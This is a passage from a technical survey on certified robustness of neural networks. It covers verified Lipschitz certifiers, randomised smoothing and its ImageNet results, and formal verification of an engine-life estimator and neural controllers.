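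Branch and bound works on networks not designed to have a small Lipschitz constant L, and it can keep splitting the problem when its first bound fails to prove robustness. If an input's margin is below Lε, the Lipschitz method can't determine whether the network is robust there.

### A certifier with a machine-checked proof

The certificate is simple enough that one can verify the program that issues it. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) verified such a program in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, after finding serious faults in the one that Leino and colleagues had published.

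One fault was in how the program computed spectral norms. To avoid dividing by zero, it added 10⁻⁹ to the length of a vector before dividing by it. When the weights are very small, the length is far below 10⁻⁹, so the computed norm is much too low. Tobler and colleagues took an ordinary, non-robust classifier of handwritten digits and repeatedly halved the weights in one layer while doubling those in the next. The product of the true norms stayed the same, but the L that the program computed fell sharply. The program reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, but Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the test images it had certified.

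The program also mishandled ties. If all scores were equal, it certified the input for every ε, although such an input lies on the boundary between classes.

Tobler and colleagues wrote their replacement in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier that checks code against its specification. The program first computes an L for every pair of classes, once per network, by multiplying the norms of all layers but the last by the length of the difference between the two classes' rows in the last layer. Then, for each output, it compares the margins with Lε. Dafny verified both stages. The specification requires that if the program certifies an output at ε, then for any input that produces this output, every input within ε of it gets the same class.

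The old program used power iteration to find the norms, and even without the bug this method errs by underestimating them. It starts with a random vector, multiplies it repeatedly by WᵀW and measures how much W stretches the result. W stretches no vector by more than the norm of W, so stopping early gives a value that is too low, which makes L too small and the proved radius too large. For example, a matrix that doubles x1 and leaves x2 unchanged has norm 2, but it stretches the vector (1, 1) by a factor of only 1.58, and if the search starts at (0, 1), the estimate remains 1 however many steps are run.

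Tobler and colleagues instead use Gram iteration, which approaches the spectral norm from above. It replaces W by WᵀW several times and then takes the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries, which is never below the spectral norm. Each replacement squares the spectral norm, so after n replacements the method takes the square root n times to get a bound for the original W. Stopping early makes the bound less precise, but it is still sound. For the first layer of the small example, the successive bounds are 2, 1.68, 1.54 and 1.48, and they approach √2 ≈ 1.41.

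The proof uses three textbook facts without proving them: the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and the two facts about norms that Gram iteration relies on. It covers only fully connected ReLU networks without biases. It also assumes that the network computes with exact real numbers, so rounding can still produce false certificates. Murray (2026) prevents this in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* by adding an allowance for rounding to the check.

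The verified program certified 95.74% of the MNIST test images at ε = 0.3, on a network with eight hidden layers of 128 neurons. The unverified program certified 95.76%. Attacks showed that the true figure is at most 1.72 points above the verified program's result. Computing L took 17 minutes, after which each output took about 8 milliseconds. Tobler and colleagues report median times between 10 milliseconds and 7.3 seconds for other verifiers on comparable networks.

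CIFAR-10 was much harder. Computing L took 19 hours because the program works with exact fractions. Certified accuracy at a radius of 0.141 (about 36/255) was 35.95%, while the best unverified result the paper cites was 78.1%. Nearly all of this gap comes from the simple type of network, since the unverified program scored only 0.22 percentage points higher on the same network.

### The cost in accuracy

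Networks with a small Lipschitz constant misclassify more unaltered images than ordinary networks do. In *Pay attention to your loss*, Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) argue that these networks can still express complicated decisions, contrary to a common explanation for the extra errors. Dividing all scores of any ordinary network by its Lipschitz constant gives a network with a constant of 1 that makes exactly the same predictions. They also trained a network with constant 1 to fit 99.96% of the CIFAR-100 training images after assigning the labels at random.

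That answers the objection about accuracy alone, but not the objection about accuracy and robustness together. Dividing the scores by L also divides the margins by L, so the rescaled network has the same tiny proved radii as the original.

Béthune and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the loss. With two classes, the usual loss is log(1 + e^(−τm)), where m is the margin and τ is a temperature normally left at 1. If τ is small, training keeps increasing the margins on images that are already classified correctly, to the detriment of difficult ones. With a well-chosen τ, a small network with constant 1 reached 88.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10. But a larger τ also gives smaller certificates, so tuning it only chooses a point on the trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

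Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, argue that the main problem is too little data. They prove that robust learning can require exponentially more examples than ordinary learning. For 50,000 training examples, their construction uses inputs with 23 numbers. The first 22 are each 1 or −1, and the last is a tiny number whose sign is the label. A classifier that uses only the last number is always right, but a tiny change to the input can make it wrong. The label can also be found from the first 22 numbers, using a random table with about 4.2 million entries. A classifier that used this table would be accurate and robust. But the training examples reveal at most 1.2% of the table, so on average any learning method does barely better than guessing on the rest.

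Real photographs are less extreme, but Prach and Lampert similarly found that networks could classify CIFAR-10 images well using only directions in which the images hardly vary. A robust classifier can't rely on those directions. They also found that robust architectures fit the training images robustly and fail mainly on new images. According to Brau and colleagues, Prach and Lampert measured a gain of about 5% in certified accuracy for each doubling of the training set.

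The LipNeXt results partly support this. On CIFAR-10, going from 64 to 256 million parameters lowered certified accuracy at 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%, and adding artificial images raised it to 54.9%. But on 400 ImageNet classes, widening the network without adding data raised certified accuracy at ε = 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%, so network size was still limiting accuracy there.

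## Guarantees for large image models by adding random noise

Randomised smoothing adds random noise to the inputs of an existing classifier, and its guarantee applies to the classifier and noise combined. It doesn't require the special layers that LipNeXt uses throughout, or the knowledge of a network's weights that verifiers need. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved the theorem that most later work relies on. They applied it to full-resolution ImageNet photographs, which no other method with proofs could handle at the time. Lécuyer and colleagues had already proposed this kind of smoothing as a defence, but their proof guaranteed robustness only within a smaller radius around each input.

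### A vote among noisy copies

Take any classifier f, the base classifier. The smoothed classifier g adds random noise to an image x many times, runs f on each noisy copy, and answers with the class that f is most likely to return:

g(x) = the class c for which P(f(x + noise) = c) is largest.

The noise is Gaussian. Every colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1, receives its own random change with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.

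Suppose f returns class A on noisy copies of x with probability at least pA, and every other class with probability at most pB, where pA ≥ pB. The theorem guarantees that g answers A for every image at an ℓ2 distance from x of less than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) ≈ 2.33. If we know only that the other classes share the remaining probability, then pB = 1 − pA and the formula becomes R = σΦ⁻¹(pA). With σ = 0.5 and pA = 0.99, R is about 1.16.

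The noise is far larger than the changes it protects against. An ImageNet photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, so noise with σ = 0.5 moves the image by an ℓ2 distance of about 194.

### Why a small shift cannot change the vote

The noisy copies of x form a cloud of points. If an attacker moves the image by δ, the whole cloud moves by δ. With pA = 0.99, the region where f outputs A contains at least 99% of the old cloud, but we don't know the region's shape. The proof therefore uses the worst possible shape, which contains 99% of the old cloud and as little as possible of the new one.

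Neyman and Pearson solved this problem in 1933 for statistical tests. Their lemma tells us to fill the region with the points where the new cloud is thinnest relative to the old. At a point z, the ratio of the two densities is

exp((δ·(z − x) − ‖δ‖²/2)/σ²),

which depends only on how far z lies in the direction of δ. The worst region is therefore everything on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to δ. To contain 99% of the old cloud, the boundary has to be 2.33σ ≈ 1.16 away from x. If the attacker moves the image a distance of 1 towards the boundary, 63% of the new cloud is still on A's side. At 1.16 the share reaches one half. Any shorter move leaves A with a majority, whatever the true shape of the region.

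With more than two classes, the same argument gives an upper limit on each competitor's share after the move, and A stays ahead as long as ‖δ‖ is below R. One can also read the theorem as a Lipschitz certificate, because two other groups showed in 2019 that Φ⁻¹ of a class's probability changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance. The difference between two classes' values then has a Lipschitz constant of 2/σ, and R is the margin divided by that constant.

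### In what sense the radius is the best possible

A classifier with the worst region can exist. Cohen and colleagues used this to prove that, for every δ longer than R, some base classifier has the same pA and pB, but its smoothed version changes its answer at x + δ. Nobody can therefore prove a larger radius from pA, pB and σ alone.

For a particular network, the true radius can be much larger than R. Cohen and colleagues give an example whose input is a single number. Let f output B between −0.67 and 0.67 and A everywhere else, with σ = 1. At the input 0, the noisy input falls outside the interval with probability 50.3%, so g outputs A, and R is only 0.007. But as the input moves away from 0, the noisy input is even less likely to fall inside the interval. So g outputs A everywhere, and its true radius is infinite.

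### Sampling, abstention and the chance of error

For a neural network, no one can calculate pA exactly. Cohen and colleagues estimate it as follows:

1. Run f on 100 noisy copies and take the most frequent class as A.
2. Run f on n = 100,000 new noisy copies and count the votes for A.
3. From this count, compute a lower bound on pA with a standard confidence interval (Clopper–Pearson). The bound is too high with probability at most α = 0.001.
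4. If the bound is at most 0.5, abstain. Otherwise report A and the radius σΦ⁻¹(pA), with the bound in place of pA.

A lower bound of 0.99 requires about 99,100 votes out of 100,000. The second step needs new copies because reusing the first step's votes would make the winning class look stronger than it is. If the first step picks the wrong class, that class will usually get less than half of the new votes, and the procedure abstains.

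For each image, the chance of reporting a radius within which g is not robust is at most 0.1%. Certified accuracies are therefore approximate, but the correction is small. Cohen and colleagues measured 49% on 500 ImageNet images, and by their correction formula the true figure for those images is at least 48.2%, with 99% confidence. Testing only 500 images adds more uncertainty, with a standard error of about two percentage points.

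Sampling also caps the radius. Even if all n copies agree, the bound on pA is only α^(1/n). For n = 100,000 this is 0.99993, so R can't exceed about 3.8σ. Ten times as many samples would raise the cap only to about 4.35σ. Large radii therefore require a large σ, which lowers accuracy. The smoothed classifier of Cohen and colleagues had a standard accuracy of 67% at σ = 0.25 and 44% at σ = 1.

If a user wants only g's answer and no radius, far fewer copies are enough. With 100 copies, the program took 0.15 seconds per image and abstained on 12% of images; with 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An attacker who can't change g's answer may still be able to make the program abstain by bringing the vote close to a tie.

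### Results on ImageNet since 2019

The base classifier has to recognise very noisy images, which an ordinary classifier can't do because they are unlike anything in its training data. Cohen and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on noisy photographs. *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (2021) combined several such networks.

In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) avoided new training by using a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images, to clean up each noisy copy before an existing classifier labelled it. The theorem still applies because the two networks together count as f. They denoised in a single step because repeated denoising, though it made the images sharper, also added details that could belong to another class.

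The table gives certified accuracy in percent at five ℓ2 radii. In every row but the last, the researchers chose the best σ separately for each radius, so a row can combine results from several classifiers.

| Method | Samples per image | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on noisy images, 2019 | 100,000 | 49 | 37 | 29 | 19 | 12 |
| Several networks combined, 2021 | 100,000 | 57.0 | 44.6 | 38.4 | 28.6 | 21.2 |
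| Diffusion denoising, 2022 | 10,000 | 71.1 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 29.5 | 13.1 |
| One network that denoises and classifies, 2025 | 100,000 | 64.0 | 51.2 | 40.0 | 32.6 | – |
| Noise level chosen for each image, 2025 | 10,000 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 | – |

These figures are much higher than those from deterministic certificates. The largest LipNeXt certified 22.4% at radius 1, compared with 54.3% for diffusion denoising. Part of the difference arises because Carlini and colleagues used a classifier trained on additional images.

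Diffusion denoising does poorly at radius 3. Carlini and colleagues suspect that when the noise is heavy, the diffusion model adds content that was not in the original image. Using 10,000 samples instead of 100,000 probably contributes too. With σ = 1, certifying a radius of 3 allows only 3 of 10,000 noisy samples to be classified differently from the majority, but about 100 of 100,000.

Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, trained a single network to represent noisy and clean versions of an image in the same way, so it needs no separate denoiser. They report better results than diffusion denoising at every radius, but they re-ran that older method with a smaller classifier, and this version certified only 61.0% at radius 0.5. The older method's original figures at radii 0.5 and 1 are higher than theirs.

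The choice of classifier may also explain a larger discrepancy. *DiffSmooth* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reported 53.0% at radius 1.5, far above anything in the table, but Lei and colleagues got at most 28.2% when they ran that method with another classifier.

*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) presents a method that chooses σ for each image, since different radii need different values. One smoothed classifier picks σ, and a second uses it to classify the image. The guarantee holds within the smaller of two radii, one for the choice of σ and one for the class, and the two failure probabilities add up. Some earlier proofs for noise that varies with the input were invalid, but Sun and colleagues had theirs checked in the proof language Lean. In their tests, ordinary smoothing with a fixed σ of 0.5 certified 52.4% of images at radius 1, against 48.0% for the dual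 method, but none at radius 2, where the dual method certified 17.0%.

Other recent work tries to improve the denoising. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) trains the classifier on the denoiser's worst mistakes and reports a new best result on ImageNet. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) extends the certificate to denoising in many steps that adapt to the image.

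### The cost of 100,000 votes

Certifying one ImageNet photograph took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds. Lei and colleagues measured 3 minutes 52 seconds for diffusion denoising with 10,000 samples, and 52 minutes for a variant that denoises in several steps and repeats the vote. Their own network took 6 seconds with 10,000 samples, and the deeper version in the table took 1 minute 41 seconds with 100,000 samples.

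When checking only whether an image is robust at one chosen radius, the program can often stop sampling early. The 2021 work on combined networks samples in stages and divides α among them, so the overall chance of error stays the same. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) improves on this with confidence bounds that remain valid whenever sampling stops. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5, its method needed 531 samples on average, compared with 1,976 for the staged method.

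Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, go further by replacing the noisy runs with a calculation. They approximate the network near x by a linear function, work out how noise would spread through it, and sample from the resulting distribution of class probabilities. This was up to 494 times faster on small devices, but the confidence bound now applies to the approximation. If the approximation overstates pA, the reported radius is too large, and the theorem of Cohen and colleagues does not guard against this. Lin and colleagues offer a theoretical justification, but a linear approximation is normally accurate only for small changes, and smoothing noise changes a large image by a large total amount.

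### Why the theorem carries over to new models

The proof uses only the probabilities with which f returns each class, so it holds for any layers, activation functions or weights, and even if f is itself random. Interval bounds and Lipschitz constants, by contrast, need a new calculation for every new kind of layer, and Lipschitz constants have so far not given useful radii for transformers. Carlini and colleagues smoothed a transformer classifier with 305 million parameters, using a diffusion model with another 552 million.

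*KAN-Robust-Bench* (2026) applies the theorem unchanged to Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which learn the shapes of their activation functions. *Beyond Classification* (2025) applies diffusion denoising to images before passing them to large general-purpose vision models, and studies tasks other than classification.

*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) smooths a detector built on a language model. Its measured robustness under attack was above the certified accuracy in every test, as expected if the guarantee holds. But this is a weak check, because the researchers designed the attacks against a different model and counted only inputs that the detector had classified correctly before the attack.

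### Is a 0.1% chance of error acceptable?

Hu and colleagues argue that even a false-certificate rate below 0.1% makes smoothing unsuitable for security-critical uses, where a guarantee must be absolute. They add that a lower rate would take many more samples. This second objection is weaker than it sounds, because when all votes agree, doubling the number of samples n lets α fall from one in a thousand to one in a million without changing the bound α^(1/n). Cohen and colleagues also found that certified accuracy depends little on α.

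α stays above zero however many samples are taken, so certainty requires another method. The stated α also assumes exact Gaussian noise and exact arithmetic, and floating-point rounding can invalidate a certificate.

### The guarantee belongs to the vote

The theorem is about g, so it doesn't make the base network f robust. If someone certifies the vote and then runs f alone to save time, the guarantee no longer applies. In the example with a single number, f answers B at 0, although the certificate at 0 is for A.

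The usual reply is that one can deploy g itself, but g is less accurate than the original classifier and takes more computation to run. The classifier that Carlini and colleagues used is right on 88.6% of ImageNet images by itself, 82.8% when smoothed with σ = 0.25, and 60.0% with σ = 1. The deployed program also only estimates g from a finite number of votes, so it has a small chance of returning a different class from g.

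### Why ℓ∞ guarantees shrink

Changing every one of d colour values by ε moves the image an ℓ2 distance of ε√d. A certified ℓ2 radius of R therefore guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only R/√d, as *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) explains. For an ImageNet photograph, √d is about 388, so the radius of 1.16 from the example shrinks to 0.003, or three quarters of one brightness level. Certifying ε = 8/255 would require R = 12.2. Since R is capped at 3.8σ, σ would have to be at least 3.2, more than three times the entire brightness range.

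A different kind of noise would not help much. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, proved that for a large class of noise distributions the largest provable ℓ∞ radius shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, as it does for Gaussian noise. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, proved that any noise that guarantees ℓ∞ robustness for every base classifier must grow in proportion to ε√d in 99% of the pixels. They conclude that the noise will eventually obscure the image.

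Cohen and colleagues had pointed out that larger images can tolerate more noise. If we enlarge a picture from 56 by 56 to 224 by 224 pixels, 16 pixels repeat what one showed before. Averaging them reduces the noise by a factor of four, so we can use four times the σ and get four times the ℓ2 radius. Since √d is also four times as large, the ℓ∞ radius stays the same. More pixels therefore don't have to reduce the ℓ∞ radius if the extra ones mostly repeat information. Carlini and colleagues, however, used the same three values of σ, from 0.25 to 1, for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. An equal ℓ2 radius then gives an ℓ∞ radius one seventh as large on ImageNet.

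It is less clear whether ℓ2 radii also shrink as the dimension d grows. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) argues that they do, citing an upper limit of 5/√d times the radius of a ball that contains roughly a share pA of the noise. But for Gaussian noise in many dimensions, that ball has a radius of about σ√d, so the limit is about 5σ regardless of d. This limit therefore forces the ℓ2 radius to shrink only if σ shrinks.

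The 2023 survey lists two other responses: reducing the input's dimension and double sampling. Double sampling also measures the votes under a second noise distribution. These votes give information about f that pA and pB don't, so the method can prove a radius larger than R without contradicting the optimality result.

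## Performance requirements for an engine-life estimator and for learned controllers

Many networks in engineering output a quantity instead of a class, such as the number of hours a part will last or the torque a motor should apply. Requirements for such a network limit how large its output may be or how the output may change with the input. Verifiers can often check these requirements with the same bounds they use for classification margins. Verification is harder when the output controls a machine, because the requirement then concerns everything the machine does afterwards.

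### How long will a bearing last?

The aircraft supplier Collins Aerospace has a convolutional network that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings. Maintenance staff use the estimates on the ground. The network's input is a window of recent sensor data, with several measurements at each time step. *IPC Project ForMuLA*, from the European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA), summarises an April 2023 report in which Collins and EASA applied formal methods (mathematical techniques for specifying and proving what a system does) to this network.

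One requirement is stability: a small change in the measurements should change the estimate only a little. Take a test input a, let rᵢ be the largest permitted change in the i-th measurement, and let τ be the largest acceptable change in the estimate f. The specification is

f(a) − τ ≤ f(x) ≤ f(a) + τ for every x with |xᵢ − aᵢ| ≤ rᵢ.

Since a is fixed, f(a) is a constant. If it is 200 hours and τ is 10, the verifier must prove that 210 − f(x) and f(x) − 190 are both nonnegative everywhere in the box. These two quantities replace a classifier's margins, and the bounding methods work unchanged. Ducoffe (2024), in *Robustness Verification*, writes the same condition for networks with several outputs as a single maximum over the box that must not exceed zero.

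Monotonicity is a requirement on the direction of change. If a measurement such as vibration rises as the bearing wears, a higher value should never lead to a longer estimate:

f(x′) ≤ f(x) whenever x′ shows at least as much wear as x.

This compares two runs of the network, and both inputs are unknown. A simpler local version replaces x with a test input a and requires that no increase in wear up to, say, 20% raises the estimate above f(a). This is an ordinary property of one run, but it is weaker. Suppose the estimate is 100 hours at a, 60 hours with 10% more wear and 90 hours with 20% more. The local property holds, although the estimate rises by 30 hours when the added wear goes from 10% to 20%.

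To check the full version, a verifier can use two copies of the network and bound the difference f(x + d) − f(x) for all d ≥ 0. Bounding each copy separately gives bounds that are too loose, because it ignores that both copies depend on the same x. For f(x) = 5 − x, with x and d between 0 and 1, f(x + d) can be as high as 5 and f(x) as low as 4, so interval bounds allow a rise of 1. Linear bounds express both outputs in terms of x and d, so x cancels and the difference is exactly −d.

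### What the proofs about the estimator cover

Kirov, Rollini and colleagues at Collins wanted properties that hold for all inputs, but in *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* (2023) they checked local versions in boxes around the points of the test dataset. They combined sound bounds with simulations that search for counterexamples. Their proofs therefore apply only inside those boxes, and they left bounding how far the local results can differ from the global requirement to later work.

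Collins also submitted three versions of the estimator to the yearly verification competition, where they are among the easier problems. Ladner and colleagues describe three types of question:

- Stability questions allow between 2 and 16 of the inputs to change, by 5% to 40%.
- Monotonicity questions shift a test input by 5% to 20%.
- "If-then" questions give a range for each input and require the estimate to stay within an expected range.

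In 2026 seven verifiers answered all 62 questions, proving 45 properties and finding 17 violated. The totals don't show which types of property were violated. A violation isn't necessarily a fault in the network, since an estimate of remaining engine life probably should change if several measurements change by 40%.

Verifiers can also prove monotonicity for larger networks. Another benchmark in the competition covers monotonicity and the size of prediction errors in networks for databases and video streaming. α,β-CROWN proved all 194 properties in the benchmark.

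### Standards for this kind of evidence

ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) covers the use of formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks, and sets out criteria for stability, sensitivity, relevance and reachability. Fink, Adiego and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN*, count ISO/IEC 24029 among the few standards that address machine learning in safety-critical systems, and note that these standards recommend formal methods where the risk is high. IEC 61511, the functional safety standard for the process industry, doesn't yet consider neural networks for safety functions.

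In aviation, the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have a joint committee on machine learning. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, outlines its draft, then numbered AS6983. Developers would have to show that training has introduced no unintended behaviour, and the draft divides this into three parts:

- Generalisation concerns new inputs that lie between the training examples.
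- Stability concerns small changes around the training examples.
- Robustness concerns inputs near the edge of the conditions the system is designed for.

Local robustness in verification researchers' sense is therefore closer to "stability" here, and a certificate of it may not establish what an aviation engineer means by robustness.

Cofer, who works at Collins, expected small networks with a few well-defined sensor inputs to qualify first, possibly even for the most critical functions. Networks that process images would not yet qualify. Formal proof was one of three ways to justify the absence of unintended behaviour, along with traditional mathematical reasoning and extremely dense test data. By November 2024, Ducoffe's slides referred to the document as ARP6983, with SAE's prefix for a recommended practice.

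EASA publishes its own guidance as a series of concept papers. According to EASA, formal methods can help meet several objectives in Issue 2, which covers systems that assist people or team up with them. But the ForMuLA report recommends no particular method or tool, and EASA adds that the tools need to scale better. Issue 3 was out for comment in June 2026, according to slides by ELISA (2026), a project on the use of Linux in safety-critical systems. For binding rules, EASA has a separate AI rulemaking task, RMT.0742, which is meant to draw on the findings of a research project on approving machine learning.

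### Controllers, one step at a time

A controller reads the state of a machine and outputs an action. Some useful requirements concern only a single action. For example, Cofer reports that Collins engineers used the verifier Marabou on a collision-avoidance network from Boeing. They found that the aircraft always turns away from an intruder flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away. They also found that the aircraft doesn't turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance, which was unintended.

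Sometimes the user of a verifier wants it to find a counterexample. Engineers at CERN, the particle physics laboratory, wanted to know whether a cooling tower's controller can ever set the fan speed within a given range. Fink and colleagues explain that one can ask a verifier to prove that the speed is always outside the range. Any counterexample is an input for which the controller sets a speed within it.

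Like the proofs about the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, such proofs don't show what happens when the controller acts repeatedly. To show that, a proof must also include the machine or process under control, which engineers call the plant.

### A quantity that must fall at every step

Imagine a machine whose state is a single number x, its distance from a target. Left alone, x grows by 20% per step. A small network can push it back by an amount u:

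next x = 1.2x + u

u = −x + ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(−x − 1)

The two ReLUs limit the push to 1 in either direction. We want to prove that x approaches 0 from every starting point in some region.

A Lyapunov function V makes this possible without following any path. It assigns a number to every state, a little like height in a valley, and has to meet two conditions in the region:

1. V is 0 at the target and positive everywhere else.
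2. From every state except the target, V is lower after one step.

We also choose a level c such that all states with V ≤ c lie inside the region. A machine that starts with V ≤ c always keeps V ≤ c, so it stays where condition 2 applies. If V and the system are continuous and the set of states with V ≤ c is closed and bounded, the state approaches the target. A proof about one step therefore covers unlimited time, as with the safe sets for aircraft.

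In the example, V = |x| works. From a state x between 0 and 1, the machine moves to 0.2x in one step. From a state above 1, it moves to 1.2x − 1, which is less than x exactly when x is below 5. Negative states behave the same way, so each step lowers V from every state between −5 and 5 except 0. At 5 the machine stays where it is, and from 6 it moves to 6.2.

The verifier again receives the controller, the plant and V as one network, and has to prove that the change in V is negative. This is almost impossible to prove with approximate bounds close to the target, because the change in V goes to zero there. One can therefore restrict the check to a ring c1 ≤ V ≤ c2. For 0.1 ≤ |x| ≤ 4, V falls by at least 0.08 per step, so |x| falls below 0.1 within 49 steps, though starting from 4 it actually takes ten. The region enclosed by the ring, where V < c1, needs a separate argument.

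Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark with such rings for the controller of a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) moving in two dimensions. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved 68 of the 80 properties and found counterexamples to the other 12. No other tool proved any, although two found some of the counterexamples.

### Training against counterexamples

For a real machine nobody knows a suitable V in advance, so researchers often train one, either for an existing controller or together with a new one. The usual procedure is a loop:

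1. Train the controller and V on sampled states, with a penalty wherever V fails to fall.
2. Ask a verifier whether the conditions hold in the whole region.
3. If it finds a counterexample, add this state to the training data and train again.
4. Stop when the verifier proves the conditions.

As in certified training, only the final proof has to be sound. But the loop may never end. In the example, if we ask for the region |x| ≤ 6, every controller fails at x = 6, because even the largest allowed push leads to 6.2. Retraining can't help, so we have to accept a smaller region. According to Fink and colleagues, finding valid functions for large networks is still a research problem.

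In a related approach, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer start from what control theorists have already proved about which actions are safe in each state. They use a network verifier to check that the controller chooses only those actions. If it does, the safety proof also applies to the network, again for unlimited time.

### Following all possible states through time

Reachability analysis needs no V, but it usually covers only a limited period. It starts with a set of possible initial states, bounds the controller's output over this set, and computes a new set that contains every state the machine could reach before the controller acts again. It then repeats these steps from the new set. If none of the sets contains an unsafe state, the machine is safe for the whole period. A proof that the machine reaches a goal requires the last set to lie entirely inside the goal.

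Each set is somewhat too large, and the next step starts from that enlarged set. If x in the example lies between −1 and 1, interval bounds put u between −1 and 1 and the next x between −2.2 and 2.2, because they ignore that the push always opposes x. Over the next two steps the bounds grow to ±3.64 and then ±5.37. The true x is within ±0.008 by then. The analysis therefore can't rule out that the machine gets out of control, even though every path leads to the target.

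Better tools preserve part of the relation between the state and the controller's output. CROWN-Reach, for example, combines the linear bounds of α,β-CROWN with Taylor models, which describe the plant's motion with a polynomial and an interval for the remaining error. Splitting the initial set also helps, but each added dimension multiplies the computation required.

### Twelve control problems in 2026

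A yearly friendly competition compares such tools on closed-loop problems. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe the results of four tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) on 12 problems. The table gives the best result that any of them achieved:

| Problem | State variables | Time covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pendulum | 2 | 1 s | Proved |
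| Cruise control | 6 | 5 s | Proved |
| Cart with a rotating weight | 4 | 5 s or 20 s | Proved for all three controllers |
| Unicycle | 4 | 10 s | Proved |
| Navigation around an obstacle | 4 | 6 s | Proved for both controllers |
| Attitude control | 6 | 3 s | Proved |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 5 s | Proved |
| Double pendulum | 4 | 0.4 s or 1 s | One controller proved, one violated |
| Vertical collision avoidance | 3, plus the last advisory | 10 steps | Proved for one initial climb rate, violated for three |
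| Airplane | 12 | 2 s | Violated |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 10 s | Open |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | Open |

For vertical collision avoidance, the table assumes that the pilot always chooses the permitted acceleration that brings the aircraft closer together.

The networks are small, with at most a thousand neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs. Image classifiers that verifiers handle in a single evaluation have millions of parameters. The problems were the same as in 2025, and verifiers solved almost the same ones.

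Running times vary a lot between methods. CORA proved the quadrotor's property in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach took 58 minutes and needed to split the initial set into 1,024 pieces, and JuliaReach succeeded only for an initial set a hundred times narrower in each of six variables. Running time also depends on how the controller was trained. For the navigation problem, CORA took 412 seconds to verify an ordinarily trained controller, but 2.3 seconds to verify one that CORA's developers had trained on sets of states.

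The cart-pole controller, which balances a pole on a moving cart, acts every 0.02 seconds, so errors can build up over 500 steps. CORA produced a proof after reducing the initial range of each variable to 40% of its original width, which leaves less than 3% of the original set of starting states.

In the docking problem, a spacecraft must keep below a speed limit that depends on its distance from another spacecraft. Simulations appear to satisfy this requirement, but Sasaki and colleagues report that CORA's reachable set "explodes over time", which they attribute to the nonlinear speed limit. The choice of initial states probably contributes too, because at the closest starting point the fastest permitted start is 0.396 metres per second and the limit is about 0.403, a margin of only about 0.007. With the initial velocities halved, JuliaReach completed the proof in 7 seconds.

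### A proof about a model of the machine

All these results are about equations that describe the machine, and changing a detail of timing in the equations can reverse a result. Three tools proved the single-pendulum property for a controller that updates its output every 0.05 seconds and holds it in between. Immrax models the controller as reacting continuously, and under that assumption the same network violates the property.

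The proof for cruise control likewise covers one scenario, in which the car ahead receives a fixed braking command. It doesn't apply if that car brakes harder.

Engineers can allow for some of this uncertainty by adding a disturbance w to the equations, which can take any value up to a fixed size. A Lyapunov function then has to fall for every permitted w, and a reachability tool has to enlarge its set at each step to cover them all. With a disturbance of up to 0.1 per step, V in the earlier example falls only for |x| between 0.125 and 4.5. The machine may no longer settle at the target of 0, but once it is within 0.125 of the target, it stays within that distance.

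The same method can cover errors in the model. Suppose x really grows by 30% per step instead of 20%. The original proof of convergence from anywhere below 5 is then wrong, because the machine moves from 4 to 4.2. The two models differ by 0.1x, which is at most 0.3 as long as |x| ≤ 3. If we had included disturbances of up to 0.3, V would still fall between 0.375 and 3.5, and the proof would be valid for the real machine from any start up to 3.

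The unicycle is the only one of the 12 problems with an explicit disturbance in its equations. The disturbance changes the acceleration by at most 0.0001, so even if it acted in the same direction for all 10 seconds, it would change the speed by only 0.001. JuliaReach also treats the disturbance as an unknown constant, so its proof doesn't cover one that varies over time.

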